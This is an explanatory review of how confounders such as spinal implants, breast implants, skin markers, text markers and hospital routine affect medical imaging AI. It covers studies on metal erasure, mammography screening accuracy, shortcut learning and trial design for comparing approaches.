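The training data included no artificial replacements for a whole vertebra. Given an X-ray of one, YOLACT outlined part of the implant but gave it overlapping and incorrect labels. A developer who labels metal implants would therefore need to add examples of new devices as surgeons adopt them.

### Erasing the metal

*ARNAI*, published in September 2026, aimed to avoid that work because annotated X-rays with implants are scarce. It trained its networks only on implant-free images from a hospital in Pohang, South Korea, and used images with implants only for testing. The program processes a new X-ray in five steps.

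1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it, processes the X-ray. The code can use only a fixed set of patterns learned from implant-free spines, so the rebuilt image shows the metal faintly or not at all.
2. The program subtracts the rebuilt image from the original, pixel by pixel. The differences are large where there is metal and mostly small elsewhere.
3. A standard formula, Otsu's method, picks a threshold that splits the pixels into a low-difference and a high-difference group. It chooses the threshold that maximises *w*₀*w*₁(*m*₀ − *m*₁)², where *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are their average differences. The program treats the high group as metal, removes isolated specks and widens what remains.
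4. The program erases this area and fills it from the edge inwards, calculating each new pixel from known pixels nearby.
5. A second network, also trained without implants, outlines the vertebrae, the sacrum (the bone below them) and the tops of the thigh bones. The program then finds the corners and calculates the angles.

The rebuilt image from step 1 already lacks most of the metal, but the developers don't measure angles on it because the autoencoder also alters fine detail in healthy bone. For step 4, they tried Stable Diffusion, a generative image model, but chose a simple algorithm from 2004 because it preserved the surrounding bone better.

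Otsu's method, used in step 3, returns a threshold even if the image contains no metal, so very bright bone could end up in the wrong group. The developers suspect that something similar happens in the pelvis, where their outlines became slightly worse.

### How well erasing worked

The developers compared the program's L4–L5 angles with those of two expert raters, with and without the erasing steps. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly

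ICC = *s*²(patients) / [*s*²(patients) + *s*²(errors)]

where *s*² is the variance. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. If the true angles and the errors both have a standard deviation of 8°, the ICC is 0.5. The table gives the results against each rater where they differ.

| X-rays | Mean error, metal left in | Mean error, metal erased | ICC, metal left in | ICC, metal erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
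| Same hospital, 91 with implants | 16.2° and 15.6° | 4.7° | 0.18 | 0.54 and 0.59 |
| Second hospital, 88 with implants | 14.2° and 14.5° | 9.5° and 9.7° | 0.02 | −0.03 and −0.04 |

At the first hospital, erasing the metal cut the error by about 70%. The remaining error was larger than the roughly 3° on implant-free images, and the ICC was well below the 0.87 between the two raters. For lumbar lordosis, the curve of the whole lower back, the mean error fell only from about 7.7° to 7.3°. Neither this change nor the changes in the two pelvic measurements were statistically significant.

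The second hospital's results are much weaker. The mean error fell by about a third, but the improvement was not statistically significant after the developers corrected for testing several measurements (adjusted p = 0.077, against a threshold of 0.05). The program did fairly well for half of the patients, with a median error of 4° to 5°, but it was wrong by more than 11° for at least a quarter of all patients.

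An ICC near zero means that the program's angles did not track the differences between patients. A program that reported the same angle for everyone would also score about zero. But the ICC can also be low when an angle varies little between patients, even if the errors are small. In *Deep learning approach for automatic landmark detection and alignment analysis*, Yeh, Weng and colleagues (2021) found that their model agreed with the reference less well than doctors did on the angle from L4 to the sacrum. They attribute this to the short distance between the landmarks, but the model's mean error was smaller for this angle (4.3°) than for the whole lower back (5.1°), so the more likely reason is that the shorter angle varies less from patient to patient. Low variation could explain a mediocre ICC for *ARNAI* at the second hospital, but it could hardly explain an ICC of zero with errors averaging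 nearly 10°.

The outlines improved at both hospitals, but the angles at the second remained poor. The developers scored the outlines by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. At the second hospital, erasing raised the coefficient from 0.67 to 0.84 for L4 and from 0.67 to 0.81 for L5, close to the first hospital's results.

A high Dice coefficient doesn't guarantee an accurate angle, because it measures how much two areas overlap, while the angle depends on where the corners are. If a vertebra is 35 mm wide and 28 mm high, and a program's outline omits a 10° wedge from the top, the Dice coefficient would still be 0.94, but any angle measured from that surface would be wrong by 10°. Reporting only overlap, as the 2020 study did, leaves the accuracy of the angle measurements unknown.

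Erasing also slightly worsened segmentation elsewhere in the image at the second hospital, where the Dice coefficient fell from 0.895 to 0.877 for the sacrum and by about 0.01 for each femoral head (the ball of the hip joint). The changes at the first hospital were negligible.

The angle results from the second hospital cover 88 images, about 20% of its original postoperative X-rays. The developers first excluded more than half of the X-rays, which left 217, and then compared angles only on images that the program could measure both with and without erasing. This second restriction could understate the benefit of erasing, since it leaves out any image that became measurable only afterward. With so many X-rays excluded, the error for a typical patient at that hospital is unknown.

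### Hidden bone

Erasing the metal makes the image more like those used to train the outlining network, so the network can draw a continuous edge where it previously stopped at a screw or followed the metal. The developers write that this effect "should not be interpreted as literal restoration of hidden vertebral anatomy". The new pixels are only a guess, because metal can block nearly all of the X-ray beam.

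A plausible edge is enough for some measurements. If a screw crosses the middle of a vertebra and leaves the corners visible, the invented pixels needn't affect the angle. A cage between L4 and L5 doesn't cover the surfaces used for the L4–L5 angle, which are the top of L4 and the bottom of L5. A cage below L5 is more of a problem because it can hide the bottom of L5. The program may then extend the visible edge across the gap, which works if the hidden surface is intact. If the surface has collapsed, the program could report a normal angle for a patient who needs attention.

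Another suitable use is matching an X-ray taken during surgery to a 3D scan of the same patient. Esfandiari, Weidert and colleagues (2021) filled in the areas covered by implants for this purpose in *Deep learning‐based X‐ray inpainting for improving spinal 2D‐3D registration*. The software only has to find the position where the scan and the X-ray fit best, and it can use the bone that remains visible.

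Diagnosis is different because the evidence is often in the metal or at its edge. A loose screw can have a thin dark rim around it where bone has disappeared. Step 3 widens the erased area, so the program may remove the rim along with the screw. It would also remove a broken rod or a cage that has sunk into the bone. An erased image is acceptable as an intermediate step in a calculation, but a doctor looking for complications needs the original.

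Labelling the metal keeps that evidence. Kónya and colleagues suggest that software could use the outlines to follow displaced or failing implants over time, though they did not test this.

### Other programs trained on implants

Training on images with implants may need fewer annotations than *ARNAI* suggests. *Automated spinopelvic measurements on radiographs with artificial intelligence* (Hoppe, Rueckel and colleagues, 2025) describes a program developed on 295 whole-spine X-rays from a Munich hospital. The researchers excluded severe deformities but kept fractures and metal. Annotators marked the corners of every vertebra without labelling the implants. In the test set, 16 of 65 patients had spinal implants. If the share was similar in the development set, about 70 of its images showed implants.

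Hoppe and colleagues' program produced measurements for all 65 test patients. Its mean error for lumbar lordosis was 3.7° (the abstract gives 4.5°), compared with 1.9° to 5.9° for six doctors. But the main results don't report the 16 patients with implants separately. Yeh and colleagues also report combined results for their 2,210 images, 703 of which contained implants.

*Novel artificial intelligence algorithm* (2022) provides the most useful comparison, because it tested a program on 100 patients before and after fusion surgery. According to Jiménez Méndez and colleagues, the program's networks detect both implants and bones. It measured every angle in 98% of the images from before surgery and 95% of those from after it. The ICCs fell only slightly, from 0.85–0.92 to 0.81–0.87. The 2020 study lacks this kind of result, which suggests that software can analyze images containing metal without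 erasing it. The result doesn't show how much the implant labels contributed, because the study didn't test a version without them.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for spinopelvic parameters* (Winkler, Khakzad and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program from the French company Gleamer on 495 patients at a Berlin hospital. The program was less accurate on every measurement for patients with spinal implants, and in one example screws in the sacrum disturbed the measurement of pelvic shape. It also left a larger share of these patients unmeasured. By the counts in the paper, it measured pelvic shape in 71 of 154 patients with implants (46%) and 235 of 341 without them (69%).

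Some of those gaps are deliberate, because the software gives each landmark a confidence score from 0 to 100 and doesn't use those that score 50 or below. Withholding a measurement is safer than reporting one that is wrong by 16°, but a doctor then has to measure by hand. Winkler and colleagues don't say how many implants the company's training data contained, so the result isn't evidence against training on either filtered or unfiltered images.

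Jiménez Méndez and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of automated spine measurement and concluded that automated measurements agree less well with doctors' measurements after surgery, while doctors agree with one another about as well as before. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, and several left failed measurements out of their accuracy figures. None of the 16 included a formal test at an outside hospital. *ARNAI* did include such a test, and its result there was weak. The other programs might also have done badly at a new hospital, so this result is not good evidence that erasing metal is worse than training on it.

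Metal seems to interfere less with naming vertebrae than with outlining them, at least on CT. *SpineCLUE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a program on 194 scans from outside its training collections, including some with metal implants and others with curved or worn spines. The program named 96% of the vertebrae correctly, but its outlines were poor in the lower backs with implants. A program can partly work out a vertebra's name from its neighbours, whereas measuring an angle depends on the exact position of the vertebra's edge.

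### A trial to compare the two approaches

No published experiment compares erasing metal with training on it. *ARNAI* compares its program only with the same outlining network without the erasing steps, and that network was also trained on images without implants. The paper lists supplementary analyses of other outlining networks, patient postures and changes to the program's settings, but none of a model trained on annotated implant images.

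A fair trial would train one type of network on three equally sized sets of images: implant-free images only, a mix of images with and without implants in which annotators outlined only the bones, and the same mix with the metal outlined too. The researchers would then test each network on the same patients, with the metal left in and with it erased. Both tests matter for the networks trained on implants because fracture detectors trained on images with casts did worse when the casts were erased.

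The researchers should also vary the number of implant images, perhaps from 50 to 500, because the main argument for erasing implants is that annotations are scarce. If training on 50 worked as well as erasing, that argument would be much weaker. The *ARNAI* team could start with its postoperative test images, in which experts have already outlined the vertebrae. It could train on some of those patients and test on the others, then rotate the groups.

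The reference measurements are harder to get right, because experts can't see bone behind metal either. Two raters may agree closely on the position of a hidden corner and both be wrong. Virtual implants would help, as they would for FleXray, but the trial would also need real postoperative images. Ideally, each would come with an X-ray from before surgery to show the raters the shape of each bone.

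The main result should be the error in degrees for consecutive patients at a hospital that supplied no training images, with every missing measurement counted as a failure. The researchers should report results separately for patients whose implants cover a corner used in the measurement. If the difference in error between two methods has a standard deviation of 10° across patients, the trial would need about 200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2°. The 217 X-rays from the second hospital would have been just enough if the program had measured all of them.

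Until someone runs this trial, a developer who can annotate a few hundred postoperative X-rays has good reason to include them in training, and to label the metal if the software will also monitor implants. As with casts, erasing the metal is mainly useful for a program that was trained without such X-rays and can't be retrained.

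## Breast implants and skin markers in mammography

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes use it to find cancer before a woman has symptoms. The machine flattens each breast between two plates and usually takes two images, one from above and one at an angle. A breast implant hides some of the tissue and keeps the plates from flattening the rest.

### Implant-displaced views

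Flattening the breast spreads the tissue out, so normal tissue is less likely to hide a tumour. If the breast has an implant, the technologist can take an implant-displaced view by pushing the implant back towards the chest wall by hand, drawing the breast tissue forward and compressing only that tissue.

Park, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate screening mammography method for patients with breast implants*, compared implant-displaced and standard versions of the angled image for 162 breasts at a hospital in Seoul. The median breast thickness between the plates was 33 mm on the displaced views and 64.5 mm on the standard ones. Radiologists rated the compression as good in 56% of the displaced views and 6% of the standard ones. However, the displaced view cuts off tissue near the chest wall, and it showed the whole breast only 12% of the time, compared with 98% for the standard view.

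That loss seems worth accepting. Among 71 breasts with cancer, the displaced view showed the cancer in 47, including all 34 in which the standard view showed it. Neither view showed the cancer in the other 24. The comparison leaves out six breasts for which the technologists could not get a displaced view. Nearly all the implants lay behind the chest muscle, so the result may not hold for implants in front of it.

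Some hospitals take four images of a woman with implants, while others take six or eight, and *Two-Dimensional Mammography Imaging Techniques for Screening Women with Silicone Breast Implants* notes that no guidelines exist on how to take them. Models that combine several views are built to take exactly four images, so they might reject an eight-image examination even if every image were clear. In the British archive that Goldring and colleagues studied, 7.6% of women had more or fewer than four images, for reasons that include repeated images and very large breasts.

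Radiologists also find these images difficult. *Effect of breast augmentation on the accuracy of mammography and cancer characteristics* (Miglioretti, Rutter and colleagues, 2004) used records from seven American registries. Among women without symptoms, screening detected 45% of cancers in those with implants and 67% in those without. Specificity was slightly higher with implants, at 97.7% compared with 96.7%, so radiologists did not raise more false alarms in these women.

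### Circles and triangles

The stickers that staff put on the skin show up white on the X-ray. Circles mark moles, which could otherwise look like lumps inside the breast, and triangles mark lumps that someone has felt. Both cover very little tissue, but only the triangle gives a reason to suspect disease.

### The EMBED study

In 2024, Schueppert and colleagues tested how implants and skin markers affect a model's results. They used EMBED, a public mammography dataset from Emory University in Atlanta, which had no labels for either. They labelled a random sample by hand, then used an early version of their detector to find more images likely to show the rarer artefacts, as well as images it might mistake for them. The final set of 22,012 labelled images included 4,905 with circular skin markers, 1,186 with triangular ones, 1,815 with implants and 286 with devices such as pacemakers.

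The finished detector had an average AUROC of 0.993. Its labels for the full collection of 398,458 images are predictions, and even a small error rate matters for a rare artefact. The detector found implants in 11,084 images. If its specificity for implants were 99%, about 3,900 of those would be false positives. The real number is probably lower, because the hand-labelled set deliberately included confusing images. Any false positives would add ordinary images to the implant group and make the reported results for implants look better than they are.

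The researchers then trained two networks on about two thirds of the images and tested them on a quarter. They kept images with implants or stickers, but left out spot-compression images, which are close-ups of a suspicious area, and images computed from 3D scans.

One network was meant for cancer screening, but a harmless cyst could make an image count as positive. An image was normal if the radiologist had given it 1 on BI-RADS, the standard American scale for reporting mammograms, and positive if it had a higher category or a laboratory had confirmed cancer. In the full EMBED collection, 24% of images were positive. By comparison, *Image versus imaging* (Henderson and Litherland, 2016) reported 2,840 cancers among 310,558 women screened in the west of Scotland, or fewer than 1%, so most of the positive images in EMBED almost certainly showed something other than cancer.

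The other network sorted breasts into four classes of density, the proportion of glandular tissue to fat. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide it. The network's measure was balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in the four classes. Random guessing would score 0.25.

| Artefact | Share of normal images | Share of positive images | Positive among images with it | Screening AUROC | Density accuracy |
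|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 59% | 19% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Circle | 11% | 7% | 18% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Triangle | 1% | 8% | 66% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Implant | 3% | 2% | 19% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Device | 0.3% | 0.3% | 29% | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Across all test images, the screening AUROC was 0.86 and the density accuracy was 0.80, the same as for images without artefacts. The poor results for implants were therefore not visible in the overall scores.

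Schueppert and colleagues don't give confidence intervals. The test set would have had about 270 images with devices, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.86 could easily be due to chance. It would have had up to 2,800 images with implants, and the fall to 0.72 is much too large to be due to chance.

The researchers also applied one threshold to every image, chosen so that overall sensitivity and specificity were equal. At this threshold, the network called nearly all images with triangles positive, including the normal ones, so specificity in that group was extremely low. Specificity was also substantially lower for images with implants and devices.

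### Why triangles cause false alarms

The odds of a positive label are almost nine times as high for an image with a triangular skin marker as for one without any artefact. Ordinary training therefore rewards a network for giving higher scores to images with this marker, as it did for images of patients with chest drains.

A rough calculation of the possible effect assumes that the scores of normal and positive images follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.86, a single threshold can then give 78% sensitivity and 78% specificity. If the network multiplies the odds by nine for every marked image, specificity among those images drops to about 26%. The factor may have been smaller in the network's training data, because some marked images were also spot-compression images, which the researchers left out. Even a threefold increase would lower specificity to about 52%.

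Circles are also small white marks on the skin, and they appear on more than three times as many images as triangles. But images with circles are positive about as often as images without any artefact, and the network's AUROC for them was a normal 0.86. This suggests that the network raised false alarms because triangles are associated with positive images, not because a sticker was present.

The shortcut doesn't fully explain the AUROC of 0.79 for marked images, since raising all their scores equally wouldn't change their ranking. The task may also be harder in this group, because the network has to separate suspicious lumps from lumps a radiologist considered normal. Or the network may have learned less about the tissue around a lump because the sticker already predicted the label.

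Painting over the triangles and scoring the images again would show how much the network relied on them. This would destroy very little evidence, unlike erasing a cast or a screw. The paper does not include this test, or a test of a network trained without marked images. Training a screening model without them would sacrifice little data, since triangles appear on only 3% of the collection and screening is mainly for women who have not noticed a lump. As with chest drains, developers would need to remove all the marked images, including those with normal results.

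### Why implants lower accuracy

Implants can't be a shortcut of the same kind, because they hardly predict the label. They appear in 3% of normal images and 2% of positive ones, and the two shares are almost equal without the spot-compression images, which make up 28% of the positives.

Hidden tissue must account for some of the loss, because radiologists miss many cancers in women with implants. But hidden tissue should mostly cause missed disease, and the network's specificity also fell, while radiologists' did not. The network was therefore giving high scores to normal breasts with implants, and may have treated the large white shape as dense or abnormal tissue. The density results support this explanation. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.67 for implants and to 0.70 for devices, even though a pacemaker hides little tissue because it usually covers only a corner of the image.

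The rarity of implants probably contributed too, although the network would have trained on about 7,500 images with implants (two thirds of all those with implants), or somewhat fewer after the exclusions. Many of these would be repeated views of the same women. In the wrist experiment by Norris and colleagues, about 1,000 images with casts were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy, but casts appeared on 9% of the images in that training set, while implants appeared on only about 3% of the mammograms. Improving on such a small share of the images does little to lower the average loss.

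The labels may also have been inconsistent. BI-RADS lets a radiologist report an implant as a benign finding, which would make an otherwise normal image positive. If some radiologists did this and others did not, two similar images could have opposite labels. The equal shares of positive images suggest that radiologists rarely reported implants this way.

Keeping the rare implant images in the training data was not enough for the network to perform well on them. A network trained without them might have done even worse, but the study did not include one for comparison.

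A developer could reduce the false alarms by setting a separate threshold for images with implants, but this would not improve the model's ranking of those images. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.72 allows at best about 66% sensitivity and 66% specificity, compared with 78% for both on the other images. Giving images with implants more weight during training might do more, and the labels that Schueppert and colleagues published make that easy to try.

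### Newer results after breast surgery

An American study has since tested a commercial program, Transpara, on confirmed cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,427 routine screening examinations at Johns Hopkins. Transpara rates each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. The study compared 2,647 women who had had breast surgery, including implants, with 19,287 who had had neither surgery nor a biopsy clip, a tiny marker doctors leave where they have taken a tissue sample.

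Sensitivity was almost the same in both groups. The program rated 90.5% of cancers as intermediate or elevated after surgery, compared with 92.1% in the other women, but the first figure is based on only 21 cancers and has a confidence interval of 71% to 97%. False alarms were more than twice as common after surgery, with 5.9% of women without cancer receiving an elevated rating, compared with 2.7% in the other group. Only 5.5% of the elevated ratings after surgery were cancers, compared with 13.6% in the other group.

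This matches the pattern in EMBED, where specificity also fell, but it doesn't give a figure for implants. The surgery group also includes women who had a lump removed or a breast reduction, and scars from these operations can look like cancer. Women with a biopsy clip but no surgery had an even higher false-alarm rate, at 6.2%. A clip hides almost no tissue, so hidden tissue is unlikely to be the main cause of these false alarms. In two of Ambinder and colleagues' examples, the program had marked the clip itself.

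The program can mark only two findings in each view. Ambinder and colleagues suggest that scars and clips may use up both marks and leave none for a cancer. They recommend that companies add images from more women with altered breasts to their training data or let the software compare new images with old ones. This comparison should help with implants and scars, which usually change little between examinations.

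RSNA's *AI May Improve Cancer Detection After Mastectomy* describes a similar trade-off in women who have had one breast removed. In that study, the software found more cancers than radiologists did but raised more false alarms.

### Finding the implants

Separate thresholds, extra weight in training and separate test results all require knowing which images show an implant, and hospital records are an unreliable source for this. In *Image-Based Breast Implant Detection for Mammography Dataset Curation and Near-Real-Time Deployment*, Ishwar, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) assigned preliminary labels to the EMBED images from three sources: a field filled in by the X-ray machine, a field filled in by the radiologist, and the names of the views, since a displaced view implies an implant. When they checked the images by eye, they found that about 23% of these labels were wrong. All three sources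 agreed on only 50 examinations, while the machine's field alone accounted for 19,588.

The 23% figure shows that a developer who used these records to exclude implants could leave many implant images in the training set and discard ordinary ones. The figure does not apply to the whole archive, because the researchers selected images until they had 3,000 with a visible implant and 3,000 without.

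Software that analyzes the image itself detects implants much better. Ishwar and colleagues tested four detectors on 1,000 images, half with implants, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.993 to 0.999. One detector used RAD-DINO, a foundation model trained only on chest X-rays, and was as accurate as one built on a mammography model. The smallest detector had about 155,000 parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary computer. Most errors were in very dense breasts, which look white, as implants do.

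Small differences between detectors matter more in practice than in the test, because few women have implants. If 300 of 10,000 images showed an implant, the RAD-DINO detector would find 294 of them and wrongly flag 19 other images. The smallest detector would find 289 and wrongly flag 116, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

The detectors also classify each image separately. Ishwar and colleagues labelled a displaced view as negative if the implant was entirely outside the image. A screening service that wanted to treat women with implants differently would have to flag the whole examination whenever any image showed an implant.

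### Withholding AI from women with implants

Ishwar and colleagues say that developers of published and commercial cancer detectors do not report results for women with implants, and that American regulators do not require these results for clearance. They suggest either withholding the software from these women or building specialised models for them, but they did not test either option.

In a British trial called EDITH, two human experts will read any mammogram that the AI software can't, for example because of implants, as they would without AI. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, two thirds of whom are to have AI-assisted screening. Enrolment is due to start in May 2026. Women whose mammograms the software can't read stay in their original group for the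 main analysis, so the result will describe the service as all women would receive it. Another British study of screening mammograms, also registered with ISRCTN, excludes women with implants, so its results won't apply to them.

By contrast, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that MASAI, a Swedish trial that began in 2021, had no exclusion criteria. Women with implants had displaced views, and the researchers set the software to analyse those views. The software failed to score only 0.8% of the women in the AI group. Ishwar and colleagues cite an estimate that 2% to 3% of women in European screening have implants. If that holds for Sweden, the software must have scored most of the women with implants. The trial's safety analysis does not include the accuracy of those scores.

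Women excluded from AI-supported screening may lose some benefit. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the group without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the final rates of cancers that appeared between screenings as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This result met the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary screening.

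For EDITH, the loss would be small in absolute terms. About 440,000 women will be in the AI groups. About 1,200 of them would have implants at the 0.27% rate in the Scottish data, or roughly 9,000 to 13,000 at the European estimate of 2% to 3%. If AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, withholding it from women with implants would mean between 1 and 13 fewer detections across the trial. Even this estimate assumes that the software works as well with implants as without them, and the EMBED results suggest that it doesn't.

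Withholding AI from women with implants does more harm where screening relies on a single reader. In EDITH, two experts will still read each woman's mammogram, but in the United States usually only one radiologist does, so a woman with implants would have no second check. She also has more to gain from a program that works. Miglioretti and colleagues' figures show that radiologists miss more than half of the cancers when screening women with implants.

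Building that program will be slow because there are few cases to learn from. In nearly eight years, the seven American registries recorded only 137 women with both implants and breast cancer, and the Scottish programme found six such women in five years. Adapting a general model is more realistic than training a separate one from scratch, but it would still need images from many hospitals.

Until someone has shown that such a model works, having two human readers assess mammograms from women with implants is safer, provided that the service records the scores the software would have given. It could run the software in the background, hide the scores from the radiologists and compare them with later diagnoses. EDITH's planned study of accuracy by characteristics such as age, ethnicity and breast density could also cover implants.

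## Side markers, scanners and hospital routine

Developers can find most casts, screws and breast implants by looking at the images. Some confounders are harder to remove, either because nearly every image contains them or because nobody can see them. Side markers, for example, are so common that excluding every image with text from the Graz wrist collection would leave only about 60.

### Covering the markers

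A marker is small and rarely overlaps the bone, so developers can cover it. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a 2021 test of covering markers by Paul Yi and collaborators. They trained three copies of DenseNet-121 to separate normal from abnormal images, using 40,561 arm X-rays from MURA. The markers on these X-rays show the side of the body, the technologist's initials or both.

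| Images used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original X-rays | 0.844 |
| X-rays with a black box over the markers | 0.857 |
| Markers alone, with the anatomy removed | 0.638 |

A radiologist also inspected 500 heatmaps for each network. With the original X-rays, 89% of the heatmaps emphasised the markers. After the researchers covered the markers, 91% emphasised bones and other anatomy.

The markers alone predicted abnormality better than chance, so they must have differed between normal and abnormal images. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021), the researchers could not determine which aspect of the markers was responsible. Perhaps technologists in the emergency department, where fractures are common, used different markers from their colleagues elsewhere.

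Covering the markers improved the AUROC by only 0.013, although the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The heatmaps suggest that the network depended on the markers much more heavily than this. But a network that used only the markers should score about 0.64, so the original network must have got much of its 0.844 from the anatomy.

A heatmap can look sensible when the model's answer is wrong, so AUROC is better evidence than the heatmap's appearance. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether a DenseNet-121 was right more often when its heatmap concentrated on the chest. At the hospital that supplied the training images, this measure separated correct flags from false ones with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, it reached 0.62. The model's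 confidence did better on both sets of images, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.69 respectively.

Diagnostic Imaging's *shortcuts are bad even for ai* reports that University of Washington researchers found COVID-19 models also relying on text markers and the patient's position. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) later looked for the part of a network that responds to text. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares, and components called attention heads determine how much each square contributes to the next step of the calculation. In 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays, one of the network's 144 heads gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the chest. When the researchers painted over that corner, attention to the lungs rose by about half in those images and stayed the same in the others.

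This network had learned only from ordinary photographs, so the head was probably a general detector of sharp contrast. Further training on chest X-rays hardly changed it, and 121 of the 123 affected images were still affected.

It is less clear whether the text influenced any diagnosis. In a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, disabling the head changed 5% of the predictions, about equally often whether or not the head had focused on the corner. Disabling two more heads gave the same pattern. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also encode the text, but the results would fit equally well if the network responded to the text but barely used it. Comparing the diagnoses before and after painting over the text would help settle the question.

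### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Covering a marker does not remove differences that affect the whole image. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. One model predicted fractures. Others used the same images to predict five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 details of hospital routine, such as the scanner, department, technologist and waiting time.

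All the models did better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for predicting the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, and only 0.78 for fracture. An order's priority isn't visible in the hip bone itself, but it may affect which scanner is used or how the patient lies.

These details predict fractures because hospitals handle patients differently when a fracture seems likely. A model that used only the details of hospital routine predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve its performance.

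The researchers then tested whether the image model was detecting the fracture or the circumstances around it. They compared all 207 test images with a fracture to about as many images of unbroken hips. They first chose the unbroken hips at random, then matched them to the fracture patients on more and more variables.

Matching requires a measure of how different two patients are. Badgeley and colleagues used Gower's method, which in its basic form averages the differences over all *n* variables:

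*d* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)/*n*

For a category such as the scanner, the difference is 0 if the two patients match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, it is the gap between the patients divided by the full range in the data. Two women X-rayed on the same scanner and 9 years apart in age, in a group whose ages span 90 years, would have a distance of (0 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.03. For each fracture patient in turn, the software chose the closest unmatched patient without a fracture.

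In the preprint, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) give the results at a nearly constant threshold.

| How the unbroken hips were chosen | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Matched on traits and hospital routine | 0.53 | 74% | 37% |

(The journal version gives the last AUROC as 0.52, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58.)

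Sensitivity barely changed because every test used the same broken hips, but specificity fell because the unbroken hips increasingly came from patients who resembled the fracture patients in other ways. In the last test, the model wrongly flagged 128 of 204 unbroken hips as broken. Most of the drop in specificity would not have appeared if patients had been matched only on age and sex.

This model's design probably made it unusually dependent on hospital routine. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 pixels across, which can erase a thin fracture line. They then used a network trained on photographs to summarise each image in ten numbers that captured the main differences between X-rays. The scanner was the largest source of those differences. Only 572 of the training images showed a fracture, so the model also had few examples to learn from.

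Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. The model's AUROC was 0.99 with or without matching. It had about twice as many training images as the New York model, and 12% of its X-rays showed a fracture, compared with 3% in New York. It also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept the crop at 1,024 pixels across. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but a model that detects fractures well seems to rely much less on other clues.

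### Beer and refried beans

Researchers at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire chose a medically implausible task, training models to identify from knee X-rays which people avoided beer or refried beans. Hill, Koback and Schilling published the study in *Scientific Reports* in 2024 as *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and there were more than 25,000 of them, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reports that the patients had answered surveys about their diets.

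The models used ResNet18, a small standard network. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUROCs of 0.73 for predicting who avoided beer and 0.63 for refried beans, which are modest but better than chance.

The researchers think the models used confounders that differed between clinical sites, such as X-ray equipment and markers. In a separate conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues predicted the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with more than 95% accuracy. The centre can predict diet if people eat differently in different places. If two centres supplied equal numbers of patients, and 60% avoided beer at one and 40% at the other, a model that recognised only the centre would predict beer avoidance with an AUROC of 0.60.

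To reach 0.73 in this way, the split would have to be 73% to 27%, which seems too large for geography alone to explain. Age and sex probably helped, since both can affect how a knee looks and men tend to drink more beer than women. The prediction is therefore more plausible than it sounds, although the knee itself held no evidence of beer drinking.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove the biases had only marginal success. Hill, who built the models with Koback and Schilling, explains that a model prevented from learning one clue would learn another it had previously ignored. The models could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Removing confounders one at a time is difficult mainly because each remaining clue becomes more useful once a stronger one is gone.

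### Covering the anatomy

Developers can also hide the part of the image that a doctor would use. If a model still makes good predictions, the rest of the image must contain clues to the diagnosis. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. They trained models on full images, images without the lungs and images with only the lungs. Some masks followed the outline of the lungs, and others were rectangles around them.

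The models trained and tested on images with the rectangle containing the lungs removed had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease. One was an enlarged heart in an image where the heart was still visible.

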